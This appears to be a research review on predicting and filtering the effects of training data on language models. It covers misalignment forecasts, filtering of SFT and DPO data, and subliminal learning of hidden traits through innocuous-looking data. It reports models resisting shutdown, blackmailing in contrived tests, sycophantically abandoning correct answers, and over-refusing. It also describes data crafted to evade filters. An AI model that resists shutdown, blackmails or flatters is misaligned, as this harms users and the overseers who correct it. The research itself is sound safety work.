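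Another experiment shows why the average activation difference can't forecast how large a change will be. The researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs, then repeated it with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels changes the sign of every activation difference but not its magnitude, so forecasts based on the average would be equally large in opposite directions. But the reversed labels, which rewarded refusal, changed the model's values more. The model had already learned to refuse during SFT, and strengthening such a habit seems easier than undoing it. The method also couldn't forecast how overtly misaligned Llama 8B would become after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

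### Testing forecasts on many datasets

Researchers have tested each of these methods on only a few datasets, so it is hard to know how often a forecast would be right. Two larger collections of datasets now allow better tests.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy. Each of its more than 5,000 questions asks whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The questions don't ask how large the increase will be. The test questions involve datasets that the forecasters haven't seen and the five most capable models.

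Frontier language models did poorly when simply asked for a probability, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers did better by splitting up the task. They had GPT-5 search each dataset and write a short report on its harmful patterns, then used a model to score how coherently the data pushed towards each kind of misbehavior. A logistic regression combined four numbers:

- the score for the misbehavior in question
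- the highest score for any misbehavior
- how often the misbehavior had increased in other training runs
- how often the original model already showed it

This method reached an AUC of 0.801, and its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.134. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of cases, so the method is a modest improvement over always forecasting a 22% probability, which would give an error of about 0.172.

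The regression relied almost entirely on the highest score for any misbehavior. It therefore mostly predicts whether a dataset will do broad damage, and is much less informative about which traits will appear. This is useful for deciding whether to train on a dataset, but less useful to a developer concerned only about sycophancy.

Unlike *From Data to Behavior*, the benchmark includes mixed data. The researchers mixed failure-related examples into ordinary chat data at shares of 10%, 25% or 50%. In one collection, the forecasts stayed about equally accurate as the share of sycophantic examples rose. But each dataset had only about 1,000 examples. The researchers also measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear that the forecasts would hold for open conversation.

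The other collection comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). They ran automated searches for small datasets that look ordinary but teach a model one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 examples.

Forecasts are easy to overrate because most of the datasets induce more than one behavior. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets named a behavior that the data induced. GPT-5.6 did so in 86%, and random guessing would be right in 50%. But about 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer, without reading the data, would have been right more often than the researchers were.

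These effects often carry over to other models. The searches used Qwen3-1.7B, but 72% of the datasets also induced the intended behavior in all five other Qwen and Llama models tested. For the most surprising datasets, the figure was 53%. Paulo and colleagues found that rankings of individual examples often differed sharply between models, so a dataset's overall effect may transfer more reliably than a ranking of its examples.

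Ye and colleagues also found that some datasets did not have the same effect when the fine-tuning was repeated. No forecast based only on the data and the original model could be right about both runs, so developers should treat forecasts as probabilities and compare them with the results of several training runs. All the models in this collection have open weights, so it would be a good place to test the forecasts based on activations.

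## Why removing flagged examples can leave the trait in place

Removing flagged examples weakens a trait only if the remaining examples don't also produce it. In most of the successful tests so far, researchers had mixed bad advice or insecure code into data they knew was harmless. In the summer of 2026, three groups filtered the more varied data that developers use to train assistants, and the filtering usually achieved little.

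### Filtering an assistant's training data

Rosser and Lee worked with OLMo 3 7B. They started from the model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT in which it had read 100 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, code, instruction following and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's SFT data. They then picked seven behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one:

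- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every training example for each behavior in four ways. EK-FAC estimated its influence. A probe, trained on responses that OLMo 3 32B wrote with and without the behavior, scored its activations. Gemini 3 Flash read the example and graded it. The fourth method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on the example:

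score = v̂ · [a₁(x) − a₀(x)]

Here a₀(x) and a₁(x) are the average activations on example x before and after fine-tuning, and v̂ is the direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations on prompts that elicit the behavior. An example scores highly if the model's activations on it moved in the same direction.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of each ranking, and later the top 25%, and retrained the model. For every behavior except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing the same number of random examples. Removing the examples the probe ranked highest seemed to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but the retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviors too, so the training run had probably gone badly. For presenting both sides, they also removed more and more examples in the order of the reviewer's ranking, and the behavior declined no faster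 than with random removal.

Removing 2,500 examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, whichever method was used to choose them. This is especially surprising because only 50 of the 25,000 examples (about 0.2%) contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". However, the reviewer had instructions to ignore the topic and look for general patterns such as deference and avoiding disagreement, so it may have ranked other examples above those 50. Removing all 50 with a keyword search would have been a cleaner test.

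The evaluation used 100 questions per behavior, which is too few to detect small effects. If a model shows a behavior in about half its answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real drop of 10 points could go unnoticed. But a filter that removed the main source of a behavior should have caused a much larger drop.

Training on coding problems alone gave stronger evidence. The resulting model still leaned liberal and presented both sides, although its training data presumably contained little about politics. It used less bold type and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample, and it refused no more often than the mid-trained model. When Rosser and Lee added the examples that the probe or the reviewer had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, the model began to refuse. Together with the removal results, this is good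 evidence that those examples teach refusal.

They also tried deleting the asterisks that mark bold type from the data, but the share of answers containing bold type didn't fall. A reader who attempted a quick replication found that removing bold type did help if it covered the right data and not just the coding examples. The reader also found that the mid-trained model already used bold type in 69% of answers, compared with the original figure of 29%. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors or have used different kinds of questions. Until someone resolves this disagreement, the bold type experiment is weak evidence that editing data doesn't work.

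### The same methods on risky financial advice

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then used each method to choose half of the data to remove, and retrained on the rest.

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Misaligned answers | Share of the risky advice removed |
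|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% | – |
| Random | 13.94% | 50.3% |
| EK-FAC | 12.15% | 70.8% |
| Activation shift | 6.14% | 67.6% |
| Probe | 2.65% | 76.4% |
| Model reviewer | 0.00% | 97.3% |

The two columns rank the methods differently. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky advice than the activation-shift method, but left about twice as many misaligned answers. With 800 answers per model, the gap is too large to be explained by sampling of answers alone, but randomness in training could explain it. Or EK-FAC may have missed the most harmful advice, which would be a poor result for a method meant to estimate each example's effect. EK-FAC's improvement over random removal is only about one standard error.

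The share of the remaining data that is bad also matters. The probe missed 1,417 pieces of risky advice, which made up 24% of the remaining data. In the OpenAI experiments by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment did not appear until about a quarter of the health answers were bad. If risky financial advice has a similar threshold, a method can miss a quarter of the risky advice and still remove most of the misalignment.

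This control shows that the methods can find bad examples when they make up half the data and differ clearly from the rest. The methods might still miss 50 relevant examples among 25,000, so poor detection could explain some of the failures on assistant data. But poor detection can't explain why coding problems alone produced the same behaviors.

### Behaviors the model already had

Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT mostly brought out behaviors the model had already learned. Part of the explanation is that the mid-trained model often strayed from the question. Only 14.5% of its answers were at all usable as an assistant's reply, compared with 49% after their fine-tuning and 98% for Ai2's fully trained SFT model. As a model learns to answer questions, it will show more of the habits its answers already had.

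For example, suppose a model presents both sides in 60% of its usable answers and never in unusable ones, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raises the share of usable answers from 14.5% to 49%, the measured rate of presenting both sides rises from 8.7% to 29.4%. A filter can't find examples that taught this habit because there are none. Any data that teach the model to answer questions, including coding problems, will raise the measured rate.

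To test this, Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," which is how it often began anyway. Separately, they compared only the usable answers. Both changes brought the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one on every behavior and closed the gap completely for some. Sizable gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, the same three that were weaker after training on code.

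They also repeated some experiments on a version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, which needed four times as much training to act as an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially when they removed 10% of the examples to make it validate feelings less. This fits the idea that mid-training had already taught the behaviors, particularly since the mid-training data included an earlier dataset that Ai2 reused for SFT. However, the models that showed less of a behavior were often also worse assistants, which may explain part of the improvement.

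Refusal fits this explanation well, since SFT seems to have taught it and filtering could remove it. Validating feelings is harder to explain. In a further test, the researchers cut off responses just before a behavior appeared and had both the mid-trained model and Ai2's SFT model continue them. The continuations also suggested that SFT had taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering didn't remove that behavior from the mid-trained model.

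### Exchanging responses between two training pipelines

Google DeepMind had found that Gemini models scored about the same on many safety tests after SFT as the production versions, which go through further training. Filtering the SFT data therefore seemed a promising way to make them safer. But its language model interpretability team found that filtering often failed, and in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind studied the reasons using three traits:

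- **Date confusion** is doubting that the year is really 2026. The team measured it by having the model summarize 800 documents dated 2026.
- **Blackmail** is choosing to blackmail someone in a contrived test scenario.
- **Negative emotion** is expressing distress after a user repeatedly says that the model is wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash showed these traits after SFT, while OLMo 3 did not. The team used this difference to search for their cause:

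1. They trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts, with the responses from OLMo's own training data. If a trait persisted, its cause might lie in Gemini's pretraining.
2. They kept the same prompts but used responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a trait was absent in the first step but present here, the responses had to be responsible.
3. They used Gemini's responses for some prompts and OLMo's for the rest, to find out which responses mattered.

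Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the training responses came from Gemini but not when they came from OLMo. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 fit this pattern, since Gemini 3 Flash tended to show more of a trait if the model that wrote its training responses did. Negative emotion fell with OLMo's prompts no matter which model wrote the responses, so it seems to depend on something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts.

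The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts for which either response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 for which either response involved role-play. The table shows the results for each set.

| Responses on the chosen prompts | Responses on all other prompts | Level of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | High |
| None (prompts dropped) | OLMo's | Low |
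| OLMo's | Gemini's | Low |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | High |

Dropping the prompts about dates changed almost nothing, while replacing Gemini's responses to them with OLMo's removed the behavior. One would expect the same failure from dropping only one of the near-duplicate replies A and B, since either is enough to produce the trait. After the date prompts are dropped, the other 9,266 Gemini responses can still make the model doubt the date. OLMo's responses prevent this by giving the model examples of treating dates normally.

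The evidence that particular examples cause the trait is stronger for date confusion than for blackmail. Exchanging the responses that mentioned dates was the only exchange that changed date confusion by more than the number of responses would predict. But almost every exchange affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, increased blackmail even though all the other responses came from OLMo's data. The team suggests that Gemini tends to role-play and that training on its responses passes this on, but if so many small sets have an effect, the role-play prompts may not be especially important.

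It's also unclear how distinctive date confusion is. A reader of the Google DeepMind study ran a quick test on open models and found that two of Google's Gemma models doubted the date only slightly more than a Qwen model did. This suggests that the trait may be common among current models, but it doesn't undermine the exchange experiment, which compared versions of the same Gemini model.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

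A similar failure occurred with sycophancy in DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

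The DPO data contain no obvious cause of the trait. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact. In those 11, the user typically points out something the model missed, and both responses make the change. A model reviewer found that the accepted and rejected responses agreed with users about equally. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was the accepted one only 10.6% of the time.

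Blank and colleagues then filtered the data with Goodfire's pair score, a method that had removed much of the harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs, twice as many as in that test, did not reduce sycophancy. They also ranked pairs by how much an instruction to be sycophantic increased the probability of the accepted response relative to the rejected one. With OLMo's usual training settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000. Training on about 75,000 random pairs from one part of the dataset was enough to reproduce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy.

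The source of the responses seems to matter more than any single pair. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection. If a model C writes all the accepted responses and a model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

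where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. DPO therefore moves the trained model towards whatever C would write and R would not. This includes habits that neither model displays in the training data.

To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of models. They compared each trained model's sycophancy with ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which C and R give in. This log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's responses were accepted, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed.

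This is good evidence that the choice of models matters, but not that their sycophancy is the cause. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the same pairs also differ in quality, and reversing the labels reverses everything else the model learns from them. Using two equally capable models that differed in sycophancy would be a better test.

Goodfire found that DPO on the same dataset barely changed its model's scores on general sycophancy tests. Its results may differ from those above because the two groups trained different models and measured different behaviors. A model might give in to objections more often without praising users more.

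### Rewriting responses

Rewriting the response in a flagged example can change a model's behavior more than deleting the example, because the model then learns a different response to the prompt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the supervised fine-tuning data, then compared deleting those examples, doubling their weight and rewriting their responses. The main experiments tested whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the responses to decline made the models decline more, and rewriting them to answer made the models decline less.

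The results were similar for refusing harmful requests, which the researchers tested only on OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the model's score on jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's safety training) after they changed the examples that should strengthen refusal most, and after they made the same changes to random examples. A higher score is safer, and the model scored 0.792 with unchanged data.

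| Change to the responses | Examples with the highest influence on refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Choosing the examples by influence mattered when the researchers wanted more refusals, but made little difference on this test when they wanted fewer, since even rewriting random examples as compliance removed much of the model's caution. Adding refusals to the most influential examples also worsened the model's score on XSTest, which checks for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

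Rewriting a flagged example is straightforward when the desired response is obvious, as it is for a refusal. For sycophancy, someone has to decide in each case whether the user is right. Date confusion is simpler, since the replacement only has to treat the document's date as ordinary. The model also learns the habits of whoever writes the new responses, so a developer could replace date confusion with another unwanted trait.

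### What could explain the failures

The trait may survive because filters catch the obvious examples and leave milder ones. A reply that calls the user's worry "completely understandable" might teach a model to validate feelings even though the reply doesn't contain the word "valid". This could explain why date confusion survived, because Gemini may express slight doubts about what is current even in answers that don't mention a date. It explains OLMo's liberal answers less convincingly, because they appeared after training on code alone. The preference data also showed no general tendency to reward agreement, though a reviewer could miss very subtle differences.

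A broader explanation is that the data bring out a character the model has already learned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that training an assistant selects and refines one of the many characters learned in pretraining. If the assistant character has certain formatting habits and political leanings, almost any assistant-like data might bring out all of them. The coding-only experiment supports this idea, as do the tests in which OLMo showed more of the behaviors when it started its reasoning with "Okay,".

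The response exchange is consistent with only a limited version of this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash lost date confusion and blackmail when it trained on OLMo's responses, so its pretraining hadn't fixed those traits permanently. The three traits also responded differently to the same changes, which counts against a single Gemini character that a model either adopts or doesn't. But after the examples about dates are removed, the remaining responses could still push the model toward a character that doubts dates. Date confusion rose smoothly as the team added more randomly chosen Gemini responses, which fits this idea but would also fit the combined effect of many mild examples.

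Training data can also fail to cover a situation, in which case the model falls back on what it learned elsewhere. Removing examples can widen such gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute blackmail by Claude models in fictional tests to a gap of this kind. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model act on its own using tools.

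Their experiments also show that filtering out bad behavior may not be enough to fill such a gap. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced temptations similar to those in the tests. A judge model had checked that the assistant resisted in every transcript, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. Conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well with far less data. These experiments added training to an existing model instead of filtering its original data, so they are clearer evidence of how to fill a gap than of how filtering creates one.

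The trait may also remain because of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that looks unrelated to it. This usually requires the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it to have the same initial weights. Google DeepMind points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different initial weights, and that traits did not pass from one to the other at the same strength. The sycophancy in OLMo 3 also came from Qwen models, which have different initial weights. Another kind of hidden signal may still contribute, especially in DPO, where small differences between the two models' responses can add up over many pairs.

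If the signal is hidden in a few tokens of each response, removing whole examples is an imprecise way to remove it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) trained models on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for a particular animal, then tried to find the numbers that passed on the preference. In OLMo 3 7B, rankings of whole examples barely predicted which examples passed it on. Ranking single tokens worked better. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the 10% of tokens ranked highest by the attribution method EK-FAC had about the same effect as the full dataset. But EK-FAC worked much less well for other animals, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

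The best explanation varies by trait. An existing assistant character best explains most of OLMo's ordinary habits. For date confusion and for sycophancy after DPO, which models write the responses seems to matter most. Negative emotion in Gemini depends on the prompts, but the experiments don't show whether the cause is a gap in the prompts or frustrated responses that only those prompts produce.

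### Why filtering works on narrow data

Filtering has worked best when the trait comes from a separate set of examples. In Kowal and colleagues' datasets, half the examples were bad and the other half were good answers to similar questions, so removing a bad example also raised the share of examples that taught the opposite. In Rosser and Lee's control, ordinary conversations had the same effect.

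On ordinary assistant data, filtering has worked mainly for refusal. It worked in Rosser and Lee's SFT experiment and in Goodfire's experiment with DPO, where swapping the labels worked even better. Refusals are easy to trace and occur mostly on a recognizable kind of prompt. Coding problems don't teach a model to refuse, so once the relevant examples are gone, little else in the data can replace them.

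A developer can check for this before ranking the examples by training a copy of the model on part of the data that has nothing to do with the trait, such as the coding problems. If the trait appears anyway, removing the most suspicious examples from the rest of the data is unlikely to get rid of it.

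## What human and model reviewers catch and miss

The simplest way to screen training data is to have a person or a model read it. Reviewers miss some harmful data. Other methods use a model's internal activations or gradients, and their supporters often argue that they detect problems reviewers can't see. Few studies have tested whether these internal methods do better than reviewers on the same data.

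### How review works

A keyword rule flags every example that contains a listed word or phrase. Wang and colleagues looked for a hidden fondness for Ronald Reagan by listing his name, his relatives, his economic and foreign policies, and looser terms such as "freedom". Keyword rules are fast and consistent, but they work badly for a trait like sycophancy, because a rule that flags "great question" will miss a reply that endorses a user's false belief without using that phrase.

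A safety classifier such as WildGuard checks only for the kinds of harm it was built to recognize, which probably don't include praise for a bad business plan.

A model reviewer is more flexible, because a developer can describe any trait in a rubric. The rubric can be very short. For the preference pairs that weakened OLMo 2's refusals, Goodfire told GPT-5-mini to score each reply's toxicity from 0 (safe) to 100 (extremely harmful).

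Rosser and Lee wrote a longer rubric that also covers indirect influence, meaning habits in a response that might encourage a trait even if the topic has nothing to do with it. It told the reviewer to ignore the topic and look for signs such as these:

- accepting a flawed premise when the assistant should have questioned it
- treating the user's framing as authoritative
- avoiding disagreement or hedging when one side has much better support
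- reasoning that never challenges the user's assumptions

The reviewer had to quote the relevant passages and explain their likely effect before giving a score from −5 to 5. Ordinary helpful answers, including most answers to coding questions, were supposed to get 0, and answers that pushed back against the user could get a negative score.

This is a good starting point for a sycophancy rubric. But Rosser and Lee used the same list of signs, including bold type, for every behavior, and bold type has little to do with sycophancy. They refined the prompt by comparing the reviewer's scores on 100 examples with scores from Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison shows whether the two models agree, but not whether either can predict the effects of training.

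People can read only a sample of a large dataset. If 0.1% of the examples teach an unwanted habit, someone who reads 500 random examples has only a 39% chance of seeing one. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3,000 examples, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. People can instead read the examples that another method ranks highest, but Kowal and colleagues warn that reviewers may miss patterns, disagree with one another or find what they expect to find.

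There is little evidence on how accurate human reviewers are. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, two people compared 30 pairs of texts that a judge model had scored for sycophancy. One agreed with the judge on 27 pairs and the other on 28. But these were easy cases, because the judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. The texts were also model outputs rather than training data. Nobody appears to have measured how well people can pick out the training examples that will make a model sycophantic.

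### Harmless-looking data that weaken safety

Some data weaken a model's safety training even though no single example is objectionable. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues identified ordinary instructions and answers that had this effect. The 100 harmless instructions that made Qwen3-14B easier to attack in *From Data to Behavior* came from their work. One asks the model to talk about Lassen Volcanic National Park, and the answer says the park is in northeastern California.

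Wang and colleagues also compared training on secure and insecure code, using 6,000 examples of each. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 40.75% to 45.4% with insecure code and to 47.85% with secure code. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, and attack prompts don't measure the broader misalignment that insecure code can cause. Still, a reviewer would have flagged the insecure code and approved the secure code, although both made the model less resistant to attacks.

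One plausible explanation is that a model becomes less likely to refuse when it trains on data without refusals. If so, there are no bad examples to find, and a developer would do better to add refusals to the data and test the model after training.

The same problem appeared later with other traits, in the upvoted chemistry answers and in the thousands of ordinary-looking datasets that Ye and colleagues found. People can also write harmful data specifically to get past a filter.

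Sometimes a reviewer can see the problem in an example but can't easily predict its effect from that example alone. Goodfire found a group of preference pairs in Dolci in which fan fiction characters relax in a pond and pass gas until the fish die. The preferred responses described this vividly, while the rejected ones declined to write it. After DPO, the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. A reviewer who saw only one of these pairs might dismiss it as an oddity, and would need to see several to realize that the data consistently rewarded such scenes.

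Another group of pairs involved requests for resources on sensitive topics. DPO made the model offer many more links, nearly all of which it had invented. A reviewer could easily have approved of the preferred responses because they seemed to cite sources. To anticipate the problem, the reviewer would have had to realize that a model can learn to produce links without learning where to find real ones.

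A reviewer's score is also a poor predictor of how much an example will change a particular model, as the unequal effects of the bad advice in Paulo and colleagues' study showed. A developer could show the reviewer the model's natural response alongside the training response, so the reviewer could at least see whether the model already writes that way.

### How subliminal learning works

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for a reviewer, because the text can consist entirely of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

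1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student", usually another copy of the same model, on these lists without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal, using 50 different prompts and sampling 100 answers to each.

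In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which used a million lists of numbers, a Qwen2.5-7B student often said that it loved cats, naming the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A reviewer checking the data would have seen only lists such as "412, 533, 654".

Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, offered a theoretical explanation that depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given prompt, its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

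s = η JᵀJΔ

and therefore

Δ · s = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is a list of numbers. That change includes whatever made the teacher love cats, so imitating the teacher's numbers can make the student love cats too. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so its step could point away from the teacher's change.

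This argument covers only one small step and assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that loves cats because of its system prompt has the same weights as before. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such a system prompt acts like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to reproduce the vector's effect. In support, traits that the researchers couldn't induce by steering, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, didn't transfer through the data either. Steering also helped a model predict text most reliably when the vector and the text both came from that model.

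A later study weakens the first of these findings. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found that traits easier to steer transferred more strongly, but they could no longer detect this relationship once they accounted for how strongly the teacher held each preference.

They also investigated which property of the numbers carries the preference. They drew every number at random, independently of the prompt and the other numbers, but kept each number's overall frequency the same. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, these artificial lists retained 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models with about a billion parameters, the lists retained only 5% to 36%.

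Nobody could notice unusual number frequencies by reading one list at a time. A developer who compared number counts across the whole dataset with counts from the ordinary model might notice a difference, but wouldn't know from the counts alone that the difference had anything to do with cats.

Subliminal learning can also depend on the system prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With LoRA at rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, compared with 8.9% before training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in only 12.9%, so a developer checking for subliminal learning should include tests with the system prompt used in training. The effect was weaker at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when they trained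 all the weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues transferred a preference in Pythia-160M by training all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential.

Answers to ordinary instructions can pass on a trait, as numbers can. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student model, which was a copy of the original model, became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original model's accuracy of 26.6%.

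### Transfer between different models

The early results suggested that developers could avoid subliminal learning by using data from a different model. Later studies found that this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

"Shared initialization" can mean two things. In most experiments, the teacher and student start fine-tuning as copies of the same finished model. Two models can also share only the random weights they had before pretraining. Tang and colleagues tested these cases separately using versions of Pythia-160M and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase when it did.

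| What the teacher and student shared | Runs that exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not the random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Preferences could therefore transfer without shared starting weights, but the effect was usually small. The medians exclude runs in which transfer failed, so the typical effect across all runs was even smaller. Some effects were large, including an increase of 61.1 points between models that shared neither property. Preferences also transferred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, but only 14% of those students exceeded every control.

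Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same million lists from Qwen. After training, Llama named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before, but far less often than the Qwen student did. Each setting had only one training run, although smaller tests with two runs showed the same gap.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarizes two studies which found that ordinary language seems to transfer traits between model families more easily than numbers do. That makes sense because text can convey tone and opinions that any model could learn. When a trait passes between families through text, it's therefore hard to tell whether the text carried a hidden signal or a reviewer just overlooked mild examples. Google DeepMind had this difficulty with the date confusion that Gemini 3 Flash acquired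 from a model with different starting weights.

Reviewing the text is even less useful when the training method is on-policy distillation. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities it would have given each possible next token. None of the text comes from the teacher, so a reviewer would have to examine the teacher itself to anticipate the result. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred more consistently through on-policy distillation than through lists of numbers. Removing 43 tokens for animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

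### Comparing reviewers with internal methods

Keyword rules and GPT-4o flagged none of the Reagan data, which is the best-known evidence that reviewers miss what activations reveal. But earlier filtering largely guaranteed this result, because people and models had already screened the data and only the examples they missed were left to find.

GPT-4o found nothing, even though its prompt explained subliminal learning and told it to be highly sensitive to themes such as taxes and deregulation. But this result doesn't show how well reviewers would do on unfiltered data. Wang and colleagues also say that human annotators can't reliably identify such data, but they don't report testing any annotators.

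In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues reported that trait vectors flagged some examples that a model reviewer had missed, including romantic role-play that scored highly for sycophancy. This suggests that vectors can add to a reviewer's findings, but it doesn't show that they would do better alone, since the reviewer may also catch examples that the vectors miss. Goodfire argues that a model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn, whereas its own method measures this directly. But Goodfire doesn't report testing a reviewer on the same task in its account of the Dolci findings.

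In a fair comparison, both methods would get the same unfiltered data and the same description of the trait. Researchers would then remove equal numbers of examples, retrain the model and measure the trait. Rosser and Lee came closest to this. They built their probe from responses written to score +5 or −5 on their reviewer's rubric, so both methods used the same definition of the trait. On the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, the reviewer did best. But risky advice is easy to recognize, so this doesn't show that a reviewer would do better on subtle sycophancy.

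The comparison in Goodfire's DPO study was less even, because the probe was built from examples of the exact failure while the reviewer was asked only a general question about toxicity. Another model reviewer, GPT-4o, had already approved the harmful responses when OLMo 2's developers created the pairs. It was presumably looking for the best answer overall, which shows that what a reviewer catches depends heavily on the question it is asked.

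Nobody appears to have run a fair comparison on sycophancy. Min and colleagues didn't ask their reviewers about it, and neither a reviewer nor an activation score found the cause of the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied. In Rosser and Lee's study, no method worked on the closest behavior, validating users' feelings.

Internal methods have a clearer advantage with subliminal learning, but so far only after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after training on numbers taught it to love cats. Translating the average difference into words gave results that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". After a pilot run, this method can reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for. But it doesn't identify the examples responsible, and mixing unrelated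 text into the training data removed most of these traces in the models tested.

The table lists the studies that tried both approaches on the same data. "Reviewer" includes safety classifiers.

| Study | Kind of data | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Rosser and Lee | Risky financial advice mixed with ordinary conversations | Reviewer |
| Goodfire | Preference pairs that weakened refusals | Probe for the largest removal, reviewer for the smallest |
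| Paulo and colleagues | Bad advice | Influence scores when all the advice was bad, about equal when half was good |
| Jiao and colleagues | Rare unsafe examples | Activations at first, reviewer after similar-looking safe examples were added |
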